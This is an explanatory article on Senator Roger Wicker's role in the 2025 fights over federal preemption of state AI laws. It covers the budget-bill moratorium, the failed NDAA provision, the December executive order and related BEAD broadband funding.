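# Roger Wicker and federal preemption of state AI laws in 2025

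## Federal preemption and Wicker's two roles in the Senate

On July 1, 2025, Roger Wicker, a Republican senator from Mississippi, voted to remove a moratorium on state artificial intelligence laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing those laws for a fixed period. When blocking state AI laws came up again that autumn as a possible addition to the annual defense bill he was negotiating, he avoided taking a public side. He generally favored light regulation of AI.

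Both episodes were attempts at federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Wicker said little in public about whether Congress should preempt state AI laws, so much of the evidence about his position comes from the posts he held and the procedures that determined whether he had to vote.

### How federal law displaces state law

Federal preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when state law conflicts. Congress can therefore override a state statute when it acts within its constitutional powers. Most court disputes over preemption are about whether Congress intended to override state law, and to what extent.

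*Federal Preemption* (2019), a Congressional Research Service primer for lawmakers, divides preemption into two kinds. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". In implied preemption, courts infer this from the structure and purpose of the federal law. They do so when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that federal law occupies a whole field, as with nuclear safety; when a company cannot obey both federal and state law; or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A statute with an express preemption clause can also impliedly preempt state laws that the clause does not cover.

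Even when federal law occupies a field, some related state laws can survive. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act to displace state laws on building and operating nuclear plants, but Charlie Bullock points out in *AI Federalism* (2025) that many other state laws about those plants stayed in force.

A federal rule can also set a minimum (a floor), a maximum (a ceiling) or both. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require more. Federal law on medical devices sets both, since states may not impose requirements that differ from the federal ones. Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, calls the ceiling a "unitary federal choice" and argues that it is a different kind of decision from a floor, because it puts all the power in one institution and leaves nobody else able to correct an outdated or badly made rule. Free-market advocates reply that manufacturers need the certainty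 of a single rule to plan.

Both designs have appeared in AI policy. *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*, by the law firm Reed Smith, describes a bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee as a floor and President Trump's December 2025 executive order as closer to a ceiling. A single federal standard, meaning one set of national rules that replaces differing state rules, needs a ceiling on the subjects it covers, because a floor alone would still let states set different, stricter rules.

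### A moratorium compared with a single standard

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It was express preemption without a federal rule attached. Bullock writes that it would have removed nearly all targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing". Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, stresses that the ban would have applied to state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law.

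Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, who favor preemption, dispute the idea of a vacuum. Their *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) notes that consumer protection, civil rights and product liability law would all have continued to apply to AI. It also cites the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent, since that law blocked certain state taxes without creating federal ones. Bullock accepts that Congress sometimes preempts to deregulate. He objects to the moratorium's breadth, because the earlier laws covered narrow, well-understood subjects such as airline fares, while this one covered almost everything a state might do about a new technology.

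The moratorium also raised a constitutional question. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors there. A national standard would clearly meet that condition, but a ban without federal rules might not. No court had to decide because the moratorium never became law.

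For example, Arizona requires disclosure when someone uses a deepfake (false audio, images or video made with AI) of a political candidate within 90 days of an election. *Report One to the Legislature* (2026), from the Mississippi Artificial Intelligence Regulation Task Force, lists the Arizona statute among other states' deepfake laws.

Under the House moratorium, Arizona's statute would have stayed on the books, but the state could not have enforced it for ten years, and no federal labeling requirement would have replaced it. The House text exempted state requirements that treat AI and comparable non-AI systems alike, and a duty to label only AI-made fakes probably fails that test. The state's lawyers could still have argued that a law about what campaigns publish does not regulate an AI "system". Frazier and Thierer thought courts might read an ambiguous ban narrowly, relying on the traditional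 presumption that Congress does not lightly displace state law. That was unlikely, because the Supreme Court abandoned the presumption for express preemption in 2016. Defamation and fraud law would have survived, and a rewritten statute requiring a label on any fabricated recording of a candidate, however it was made, most likely would have too.

Suppose Congress had instead required such labels nationwide for the last 60 days of a campaign. If the federal rule were a floor, Arizona's 90-day requirement would stay in force, since a campaign could obey both by following the stricter one. If it were a ceiling, Arizona's requirement would be cut to 60 days, but voters there would still see labels during that period.

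A national standard could also leave campaign advertising alone. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) treats it as the latest attempt at preemption. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the draft would limit state regulation of model development without erasing every state AI rule. A standard confined to how companies build models would not affect a law about campaign advertising. Someone can therefore consistently oppose a moratorium and support a single federal standard, so a vote against a moratorium is weak evidence of that person's position on a federal standard.

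### Two routes through Congress

An ordinary bill needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. In 2025, Republicans needed seven votes from outside their party to reach 60, so supporters of preemption looked for bills that could get past this requirement with preemption attached.

The budget bill offered a way to pass the moratorium by simple majority, because it moved through the Senate under reconciliation, a procedure for bills that change spending, revenue or the debt limit. However, the Byrd rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of such bills. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most vulnerable to two of the rule's six tests, under which a provision fails if it has no budget effect or if its budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other aim. The National Conference of State Legislatures argued that the moratorium was about state authority,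 not federal money. Supporters pointed to $500 million of AI spending in the same part of the bill and predicted that a uniform national market would raise tax revenue.

The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises the presiding officer on such procedural disputes. If the presiding officer rules a provision out of order, keeping it takes 60 votes instead of the simple majority that reconciliation otherwise allows.

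Reconciliation also mattered for Wicker because Senate rules limit debate on these bills to 20 hours but do not limit the number of amendments. When the time runs out, senators vote on one amendment after another, often through the night, in a session known as a "vote-a-rama". An opponent of a single provision can use the session to force a recorded vote on deleting it, which requires only a simple majority. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium this way.

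The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the military, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The House and Senate Armed Services committees each write a version. Their leaders and staff then settle the differences, largely in private, and each chamber votes on the finished text, usually with no chance to amend it. A senator who dislikes one provision must accept it or vote against the whole bill, and there is no recorded vote on the provision itself.

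Because the bill is almost certain to pass, it attracts measures that have little to do with the military. In November 2025 negotiators were dealing with housing legislation and the repeal of sanctions on Syria, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. Wicker has defended the practice. When Democrats blocked the following year's bill, he complained in *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (2026) that the Senate was losing 86 further amendments, including packages on crime and drugs and on State Department oversight.

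Custom limits these additions. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said negotiators historically add outside measures only when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree". The four corners are the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber. The custom isn't legally binding, and party leaders can push against it, but it gives each of the four something close to a veto. It also gives the defense negotiators a reason to refuse a provision without arguing about its merits.

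### What Wicker's posts let him decide

Wicker became chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 2025. As chairman, he controlled the committee's agenda and had a leading part in drafting its defense bill. The committee voted 26 to 1 to send the bill to the Senate floor, according to its release *SASC Completes Markup of National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The chairmanship also made him one of the four principal negotiators of the final text, along with Rogers and the two committees' senior Democrats, Jack Reed in the Senate and Adam Smith in the House.

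He used that position mainly to change how the Pentagon buys weapons and software. When the bill passed in December, he called the result the most sweeping upgrade to the department's business practices in 60 years (*Chairman Wicker: FY26 NDAA Recognizes Full Range of Mississippi Defense Contributions*, 2025). The AI his committee oversees is military. One item in the bill authorized $10 million for Army systems, including software that helps soldiers identify drone swarms and shoot them down.

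State regulation of commercial AI falls under the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, not Armed Services. As chairman of Armed Services, Wicker could help keep a preemption clause out of the defense bill or help let one in, but he had no authority to settle what it should say. The four-corners custom called for agreement among the four leaders of Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce, and he was not one of them. Opponents of preemption lobbied him anyway. Demand Progress' letter of November 19, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), went to the four party leaders in Congress and the four defense negotiators, including Wicker.

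Wicker also sat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which he had chaired from 2019 to early 2021, working on national privacy legislation during that time. By 2025 the chairman was Ted Cruz of Texas. *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the committee's record of a September 2025 hearing, lists Wicker third among the Republicans, after Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader. Cruz released an AI framework at the hearing, intended partly to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules.

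Wicker could question witnesses, propose changes and vote in committee, and his years as chairman presumably gave his opinion some weight. But Cruz decided what the committee took up and led the drafting. Wicker therefore had only an ordinary member's say over the AI policy that others wanted to include in the defense negotiations, where he had a seat.

### State AI law in 2025

The laws at stake were numerous and mostly narrow. Fu and Phillips-Robins, using a count by New York University's Center on Tech Policy, report that 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024. Twenty-two states acted against AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Many of the remaining laws regulated almost nothing. Sixteen states set up bodies to study AI, and fifteen funded research.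 MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* counted 99 laws for 2024 and another 61 by May 2025.

The number of these that a moratorium would have blocked depends on how one reads its exceptions. The consumer group Public Citizen put the number at 200 or more, including rules on self-driving cars and deepfakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025).

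Supporters of preemption worried most about Colorado. Its 2024 AI Act requires developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in "consequential" decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. In 2025, lawmakers postponed its start to June 30, 2026. Other states had held back from copying it. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas greatly narrowed its version before passing it. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that the feared conflicts between state rules had not appeared but still could. They thought the case for federal rules was strongest for the development of AI models. Frazier and Thierer gave more weight to the laws that might follow, since more than 1,000 AI bills had been introduced in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states.

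Mississippi had very little AI law to lose. The state attorney general's office found no overarching framework and just four statutes that mentioned artificial intelligence as of January 1, 2026. One set up a technology fund, another allowed AI lessons in schools, and a third created the task force that published the findings. Only the fourth restricted what people may do with AI: it makes the wrongful dissemination of a "digitization", an image or audio recording created with AI, an election crime. (A federal ban could spare a law of that kind by exempting criminal penalties.)

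The legislature created the task force in 2025 through Senate Bill 2426. It has seven voting members, with a state senator and a state representative as co-chairs, and nonvoting advisers who include representatives of Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. Until the end of 2027, it must study AI, report every year and draft any changes to state law it thinks necessary. The experts who addressed it generally advised waiting, partly because they feared that different rules in Mississippi, Tennessee and Arkansas would hold back development. Its modest first recommendations, in January 2026, were to define AI in state law and to require public bodies to tell citizens when they are talking to a chatbot.

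Mississippi also had a good deal of AI investment to protect. The task force's report lists a $10 billion Amazon data center in Madison County and a project of more than $20 billion that Elon Musk's company xAI had announced for Southaven. A moratorium would have overridden few of the state's existing rules, and its larger effect would have been to stop the state from writing new ones after the task force finished its work.

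## The ten-year moratorium in the budget bill and Wicker's vote to remove it

The moratorium went through four versions in less than six weeks. The House version was an outright ban. To satisfy the Byrd rule, Senate Republicans turned it into a condition on federal broadband money. From then on, senators argued as much about BEAD, the $42.45 billion broadband program, as about AI. Wicker had helped negotiate the law that created BEAD.

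### The House's outright ban

Section 43201 of the House bill would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, with no way to opt out and no federal funding at stake. A state that kept enforcing them would have faced lawsuits from private companies as well as the federal government, according to *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments’ Ability*, a report by Center for American Progress Action, a progressive group that opposed the ban.

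Apart from laws that treat AI like everything else, the exceptions mostly protected laws that promote AI. States could keep a law whose main purpose was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and zoning for it. They could also charge fees that were reasonable, based on costs and applied equally to comparable systems. Shortly before the floor vote, the drafters also exempted laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

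The moratorium's definition of an AI system included hardware. Center for American Progress Action argues that the ban would therefore have stopped counties from writing special power, water or zoning rules for data centers. That would have mattered in Mississippi, which has large data center projects in Madison County and Southaven. But the text never used the phrase "data center", so courts would have had to decide whether the ban covered such rules.

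Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee tried to delete the moratorium and lost, 29 to 24. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 to 214.

### Arguments over the moratorium

Supporters of the moratorium worried that companies would have to follow fifty sets of rules. Chip Pickering, a former six-term congressman from Mississippi who now runs INCOMPAS, a trade association for internet and network companies, made this case to readers in the state in a column for the Magnolia Tribune. He wrote that one state might demand audits of algorithms while another banned some uses outright, and that small firms could not afford to keep up with the differences. He also thought inconsistent rules would help China.

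Pickering did not name a state law that did either of those things. He also wanted a "light touch national framework", which the moratorium did not provide. TechNet, another trade association, argued that a pause would give Congress time to write the rules.

Senator Blackburn of Tennessee, who became the moratorium's most important Republican opponent, did not believe Congress would use the time to legislate. "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, according to the Congressional Record. She listed bills on online privacy and on copies of performers' voices and faces that Congress had not passed while states passed their own laws.

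Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reported that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the Senate version of the moratorium. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, cited the attorneys general when she warned that the moratorium would expose Americans to AI-assisted fraud and theft. She also thought the term "automated decision system" was broad enough to cover statistical models that insurers and utilities use.

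Opponents of the moratorium had the more concrete case in 2025 because they could point to laws already in force, such as Utah's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with generative AI. Supporters were mostly warning about the future, which made it hard to persuade governors and attorneys general who had laws to enforce.

### Broadband money as leverage

Cruz released his version on June 5. It added $500 million to BEAD for AI infrastructure and required states that wanted a share to stop enforcing their AI laws.

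It was less clear what else a state could lose. A Commerce Committee aide said the condition also applied to any BEAD money the government had not yet "obligated", or legally committed, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*. That seemed to put little money at risk, because the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, had announced in December 2024 that it had obligated all the BEAD money. But another clause let NTIA "deobligate" a state's grant, or withdraw the commitment, if the state did not comply with the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) described this as a power to claw the money back.

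Axios (2025) reported on June 9 that Republicans who had championed BEAD might start to object. Wicker had championed it, but the article did not name him and there is no sign that he complained in public.

By June 23 the text called the ban a "temporary pause", though it still lasted ten years. The text also set aside $25 million of the new money for NTIA to negotiate bulk discounts on AI infrastructure. People familiar with the talks told Axios (2025) that the set-aside helped the provision get past the parliamentarian.

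Cruz published his rewrite on June 25 and presented it as voluntary. States that accepted a share of the $500 million would have to suspend their AI laws for ten years, but he said states that declined the money would not have to do so and would keep their BEAD grants. His office told reporters that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

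### Cruz and Cantwell on the $42.45 billion

Cantwell thought the revised text put the whole BEAD program at risk. NTIA had committed the money to the states, but the states had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks. In *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, Cantwell pointed to wording that blocked new obligations of funds under "this section", which she took to mean the entire BEAD statute. On that reading, a state could not pay any of those companies until it certified that it had paused its AI laws, even if it never asked for the new money. NTIA could then cancel the grant of a state that refused and award the money again with the AI condition attached.

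The compromise that Cruz offered on the floor a few days later, printed in the Congressional Record, partly supports each of them. The funding freeze, the pause and the duty to certify apply only to states that receive some of the new $500 million, so under this text Cruz was right that a state could decline the money and avoid these conditions. But the clawback clause lets NTIA take back "grant funds awarded" to a state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause, and it does not limit the loss to the new money. Cruz's office accepted that states could lose existing BEAD funds, but maintained that this could happen only if they took the extra money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025).

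Cantwell replied that states might not be free to refuse. They needed federal approval of their final spending plans, due on September 4, before they could build anything. She argued that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could withhold that approval from any state that left the new money out of its plan. Lutnick had given her some reason to think so by praising the provision in a post for "creating a single national standard for AI" and ending the chaos of 50 different state laws. A voluntary program could do that only if every state joined.

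### Mississippi's $1.2 billion

Mississippi's $1.2 billion BEAD grant came from the 2021 infrastructure law. In *Wicker Praises New Broadband Progress*, Wicker (2025) told constituents, "I helped negotiate the infrastructure legislation".

The June 5 text would have allowed NTIA to take back Mississippi's grant if the state enforced an AI law that the moratorium covered. The House ban would not have affected the grant.

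Under the later versions, as Cruz read them, Mississippi could have declined the new money and kept its grant with no conditions. If the government had divided the $500 million in the same proportions as the original fund, Mississippi's share would have been about $14 million. Accepting it would have put a grant some 85 times larger at risk for as long as the pause lasted, so a cautious state would probably have refused.

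On Cantwell's reading, Mississippi could not safely refuse the $14 million. In July the state still needed Washington to approve its plan for the $1.2 billion in construction money, and Lutnick could have made accepting the $14 million a condition of receiving it.

The House exemption for criminal penalties would probably have preserved Mississippi's election law on AI-made images and recordings. The compromise text had no such exemption, although it mentioned laws that protect a person's image and voice. The state would have lost more later, because it could not have enforced most AI-specific rules resulting from its task force until 2030 under the five-year pause, or 2035 under the ten-year one.

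Wicker had reason to dislike new conditions on this money. In the same September 2025 column, he blamed the Biden administration for imposing "so many needless regulations" that the program nearly stopped. An AI condition would have added another requirement for states. He did not draw that connection himself, and the column does not mention the moratorium.

### The failed compromise and the vote

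On June 29, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the pause to five years. A state that took the new money would still have had to stop enforcing its AI laws and would still have put its existing grant at risk. But it could have kept laws on subjects such as children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice.

The exemption covered only "generally applicable" laws that dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A state law aimed at AI copies of singers' voices might have failed the first test, and a company could have challenged almost any law under the second. Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded that night that the amendment seemed not to protect the laws its drafters wanted to save, and they expected a lot of litigation.

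The deal lasted about a day. A coalition of 140 mostly left-leaning groups attacked it, as did prominent figures on the right. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon said he had called Blackburn (Perrigo and Chow, 2025, *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*). Blackburn withdrew her support and joined Cantwell on an amendment to delete the whole section.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have "passed easily" and that President Trump had called it a terrific agreement. He blamed its failure on outside interests, including China, California's governor and a teachers' union leader. PBS News noted that he did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had also opposed it. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, since many colleagues "would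 prefer not to vote on this matter".

A voice vote would have left no record of where Wicker stood. Blackburn asked for a roll call.

Her amendment, number 2814, consisted of a single instruction to strike section 40012. She offered it for herself and Cantwell, and EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) also credits Susan Collins, Republican of Maine, as a sponsor. The Senate voted from 4:09 to 4:24 a.m., according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025). The amendment passed 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis, Republican of North Carolina, casting the only vote against. The official roll call, vote 363, lists Wicker among the 99.

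Cruz had withdrawn the compromise, so the Senate was voting on the ten-year version. Wicker never had to say whether he would have accepted five years with exemptions.

Wicker did not have to take a position in committee either. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* recounts that the committee's Democrats asked Cruz on June 11 to schedule a markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. There is no record that the committee voted on the text, and there is no known public comment by Wicker on the moratorium before or after the Senate vote.

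### How much the vote says about Wicker

Cruz, who wrote the moratorium, also voted to strike it, so a yes vote doesn't show on its own that a senator opposed preemption. Perrigo and Chow report that Republicans gave up on the provision once they saw that it lacked the votes. By then, a no vote would only have tied a senator to an unpopular provision that was going to fail. Someone with knowledge of the matter told them that even Tillis may have voted no by mistake.

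Blackburn led the effort to remove the moratorium, but her stated objection was to blocking the states before Congress had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium therefore included the senator who wrote it and at least one opponent who was open to preemption in another form. Wicker could have agreed with either of them, or with Democrats who wanted the states left alone.

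Wicker's vote on a health funding proposal about three hours earlier that night is more informative than his vote on the moratorium, when he sided with everyone but Tillis. Collins had tried to raise a fund for rural health providers to $50 billion and pay for it with higher taxes on people with very large incomes. Wicker was one of only 18 Republicans who supported her, breaking with the majority leader and most of the party on an issue that mattered in Mississippi. The attempt failed 22 to 78.

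Removing the AI provision also made the budget bill's defense money a little safer, which gave Wicker a reason to support removal whatever he thought of the provision. The bill contained roughly $150 billion for defense, a major interest for the chairman of Armed Services, and it had almost no votes to spare. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia was among the House members who said they would not support the final bill if the AI language stayed in.

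The Senate passed the bill at about noon, 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Collins, Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky were the only Republicans to vote no, so Wicker voted yes. His vote doesn't show where he stood on preemption either, because the Senate had already removed the moratorium. He might well have voted for the bill even with the moratorium, given the defense money.

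The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired House Energy and Commerce, promised to keep trying for preemption, saying "We're still gonna work it." By November, supporters of preemption had turned to the defense bill.

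## The attempt to add preemption to the defense bill

The House and Senate had already passed their versions of the fiscal year 2026 defense bill, and neither version overrode state AI laws, according to MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*. On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that House Republican leaders were circulating language to revive the ban on enforcing state AI laws, StateScoop reported.

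President Trump endorsed the idea the next day. He called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise: No AI Moratorium in National Defense Authorization Act* (2025).

The proposal apparently contained no such standard. Its sponsors never published a text, so its length and exceptions are unknown, but Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described it as overriding most state AI laws without adding a federal regulatory framework. That made it much closer to the moratorium the Senate had rejected 99 to 1 than to the national rules Trump was asking for.

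Several lawmakers objected to this gap. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, shared the industry's worry about a "patchwork quilt" of state laws but did not want to replace them without a "really thoughtful framework". Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said a federal standard that preempted the states "would be one thing", but this proposal would stop the states from acting until Congress worked out what to do.

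### Wicker's two answers

Wicker's only public responses to the proposal came on two consecutive days. He declined to comment on Wednesday, November 19, according to Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states' ability to regulate AI* (2025). The next day he said that he hasn't "been focusing on" the issue, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*, a republished Roll Call story that quotes nothing else from him. The story gives the day only as Thursday, but it places the leak of a draft executive order one day earlier, so the date was November 20.

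Wicker's remark was about his attention. In it, he did not say whether Congress should preempt state AI laws or whether the defense bill was a suitable place to do it. He made the remark two days after the president publicly asked for the provision to be included in the bill, which Wicker was negotiating.

Wicker chose not to discuss preemption publicly that Thursday, but other members of the Armed Services Committee did. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, praised how well states look after "their local concerns" and suggested including some of their ideas in national policy. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, signed a letter urging her party's senators to oppose the provision.

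Wicker made no known later comment on the proposal. On December 2, the two Armed Services committees did not immediately respond to questions for Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

### Reed, Rogers and Smith

Jack Reed of Rhode Island, Wicker's Democratic counterpart, told Semafor that he would "absolutely" try to keep the moratorium out of the bill. He argued that the states had to take the lead because Washington had so far failed to produce suitable legislation. He also expected the question to "go up to the leadership" once the negotiators had discussed it.

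Mike Rogers, Wicker's House counterpart, opposed the provision on procedural grounds, although his own party's House leaders had spent the week pressing for it. He understood that the four corners had not agreed to it, "which means I'm gonna have a problem with it", according to the Washington Examiner. Adams (2025) reported in *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* that by December 2 Rogers thought the idea had "lost its momentum" and lacked support.

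Rogers, a fellow Republican chairman, opposed adding the provision without criticizing Trump's goal or defending any state law. Wicker could have given the same answer but didn't, at least in public.

Adam Smith's position is harder to establish. Punchbowl News' *Top defense Democrat opposes AI preemption in NDAA* quoted a "key Democratic leader" on the bill who called the provision "inappropriate", but that description fits Reed as well as Smith. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning House Democrats, announced that a supermajority of its members had voted to oppose any such language. The vote suggests that Smith would have had trouble persuading many House Democrats to accept a deal, though it doesn't show what he thought or what he told the other negotiators.

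### How the custom let a chairman stay silent

For state AI laws, the four corners were the chairmen and senior Democrats of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The two chairmen, Ted Cruz and Brett Guthrie, wanted preemption. But Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, had cosponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium in July, and Democrats on the House committee had tried to delete it in May. Under the custom, either committee's senior Democrat could keep the provision out by refusing to agree to it.

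If Wicker opposed preemption, he therefore had no need to say so, because the provision would fail even if he did nothing. If he wanted it, he would have had to help win over the Commerce Democrats or ask party leaders to set the custom aside. His silence is compatible with opposition, indifference or mild support. It is harder to reconcile with strong support, since the president's appeal had given Republicans an easy occasion to speak up, although Wicker could have pressed the case in private.

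The defense bill needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate, which gave Wicker another reason for caution. A person familiar with the talks told Semafor that the moratorium was a "red line" for Democrats, so fighting for it could have endangered Wicker's first defense bill as chairman.

Party leaders could still have overridden the committees, but Majority Leader John Thune showed little eagerness to do so. In early December he called the moratorium "controversial" and said "Both sides are kind of dug in", according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*. He thought the White House was still looking for a version that "preserves states' rights".

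Scalise conceded to reporters on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", but said Republicans were "still looking at other places". Broadband Breakfast attributed the provision's failure to fierce opposition from Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors. No published account credits Wicker with blocking it.

### The final bill

Negotiators released the compromise text on Sunday, December 7. The text, more than 3,000 pages long, left out preemption and several other technology measures, MeriTalk reported. One was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made American chip companies offer their products to domestic buyers before selling abroad.

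The bill still contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). One required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Another ordered a standard method for assessing the AI models the department uses, and a third banned certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These rules apply to the military's own AI, and Wicker's committee had the authority to write them.

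The Senate passed the bill on December 17. In a statement that day, Senator Roger Wicker listed the bill's benefits for Mississippi, including $528.7 million for the state's bases, defense companies and university laboratories. The statement mentions AI only as a military technology. It does not mention state AI laws, preemption or the attempt to add it to the bill.

### The December 2025 executive order

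During the negotiations, the White House drafted an executive order as an alternative. News of the draft leaked on November 19, and by November 21 the administration had reportedly shelved it. After the attempt to use the defense bill failed, three people familiar with the matter told Axios that the order was under consideration again. Trump announced a "ONE RULE" order the morning after the defense bill's text came out, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025).

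President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11. An executive order cannot displace a state statute on its own. It can only direct federal officials to use their existing powers, and this one directed them to use several.

The attorney general was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is challenging state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The grounds listed in the November draft were that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. According to the law firm Wiley's *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* (2025), the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI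 models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to issue a policy statement on AI.

The order also used broadband money as leverage, as Cruz had tried to do in the summer. It made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left in a state's grant after it has paid for building networks. These funds totaled about $21 billion nationwide because the administration had rewritten the program's rules to cut construction costs. The condition did not apply to the construction money.

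Critics questioned whether the administration had the power to do any of this. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said nobody disputes that Congress can preempt state AI laws, but the president cannot. He thought the government would probably lose cases based on interstate commerce and might lack standing to bring them. Drew Garner of the Benton Institute for Broadband & Society, which promotes wider internet access, saw nothing in the BEAD statute that would let the administration withhold the money over AI laws.

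Hall expected the order to work mainly by making state legislators nervous. The evidence since then is mixed. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI. But Colorado had postponed the original act before the order, so the order can't fully explain the change. Elsewhere, states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

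The funding threat was still vague in February 2026. At a Senate hearing that month, the chair, Kansas Republican Jerry Moran, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the administration might retroactively tie BEAD money to state AI laws. The Free State Foundation (2026) reported that Lutnick put off answering. In July, the FTC sought comment on a policy statement that treated a law like Colorado's original act as impliedly preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

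### Wicker's bill on leftover broadband money

On December 18, 2025, a week after Trump signed the order, Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the SUCCESS for BEAD Act in the Senate. The bill concerns the leftover money that the order threatened to withhold. It would direct states to spend that money on projects such as wholesale fiber, mobile networks, undersea cables, emergency-call systems and training for telecommunications and AI workers, and would prohibit spending it on data centers.

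The bill contains no condition based on state AI laws and does not mention the executive order. Fierce Network's *New Senate bill wants to secure BEAD non-deployment funds* noted the contrast with the order at the time.

Even so, the bill provides that "Notwithstanding any other provision of this section", a state "shall use all remaining amounts" for grants to eligible projects. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with the order's funding condition if a federal notice barred a state from using the money. The bill would also delete one of the two clauses that let NTIA, the agency that runs the program, move a state's BEAD money to other states, leaving only the clause on failed applications.

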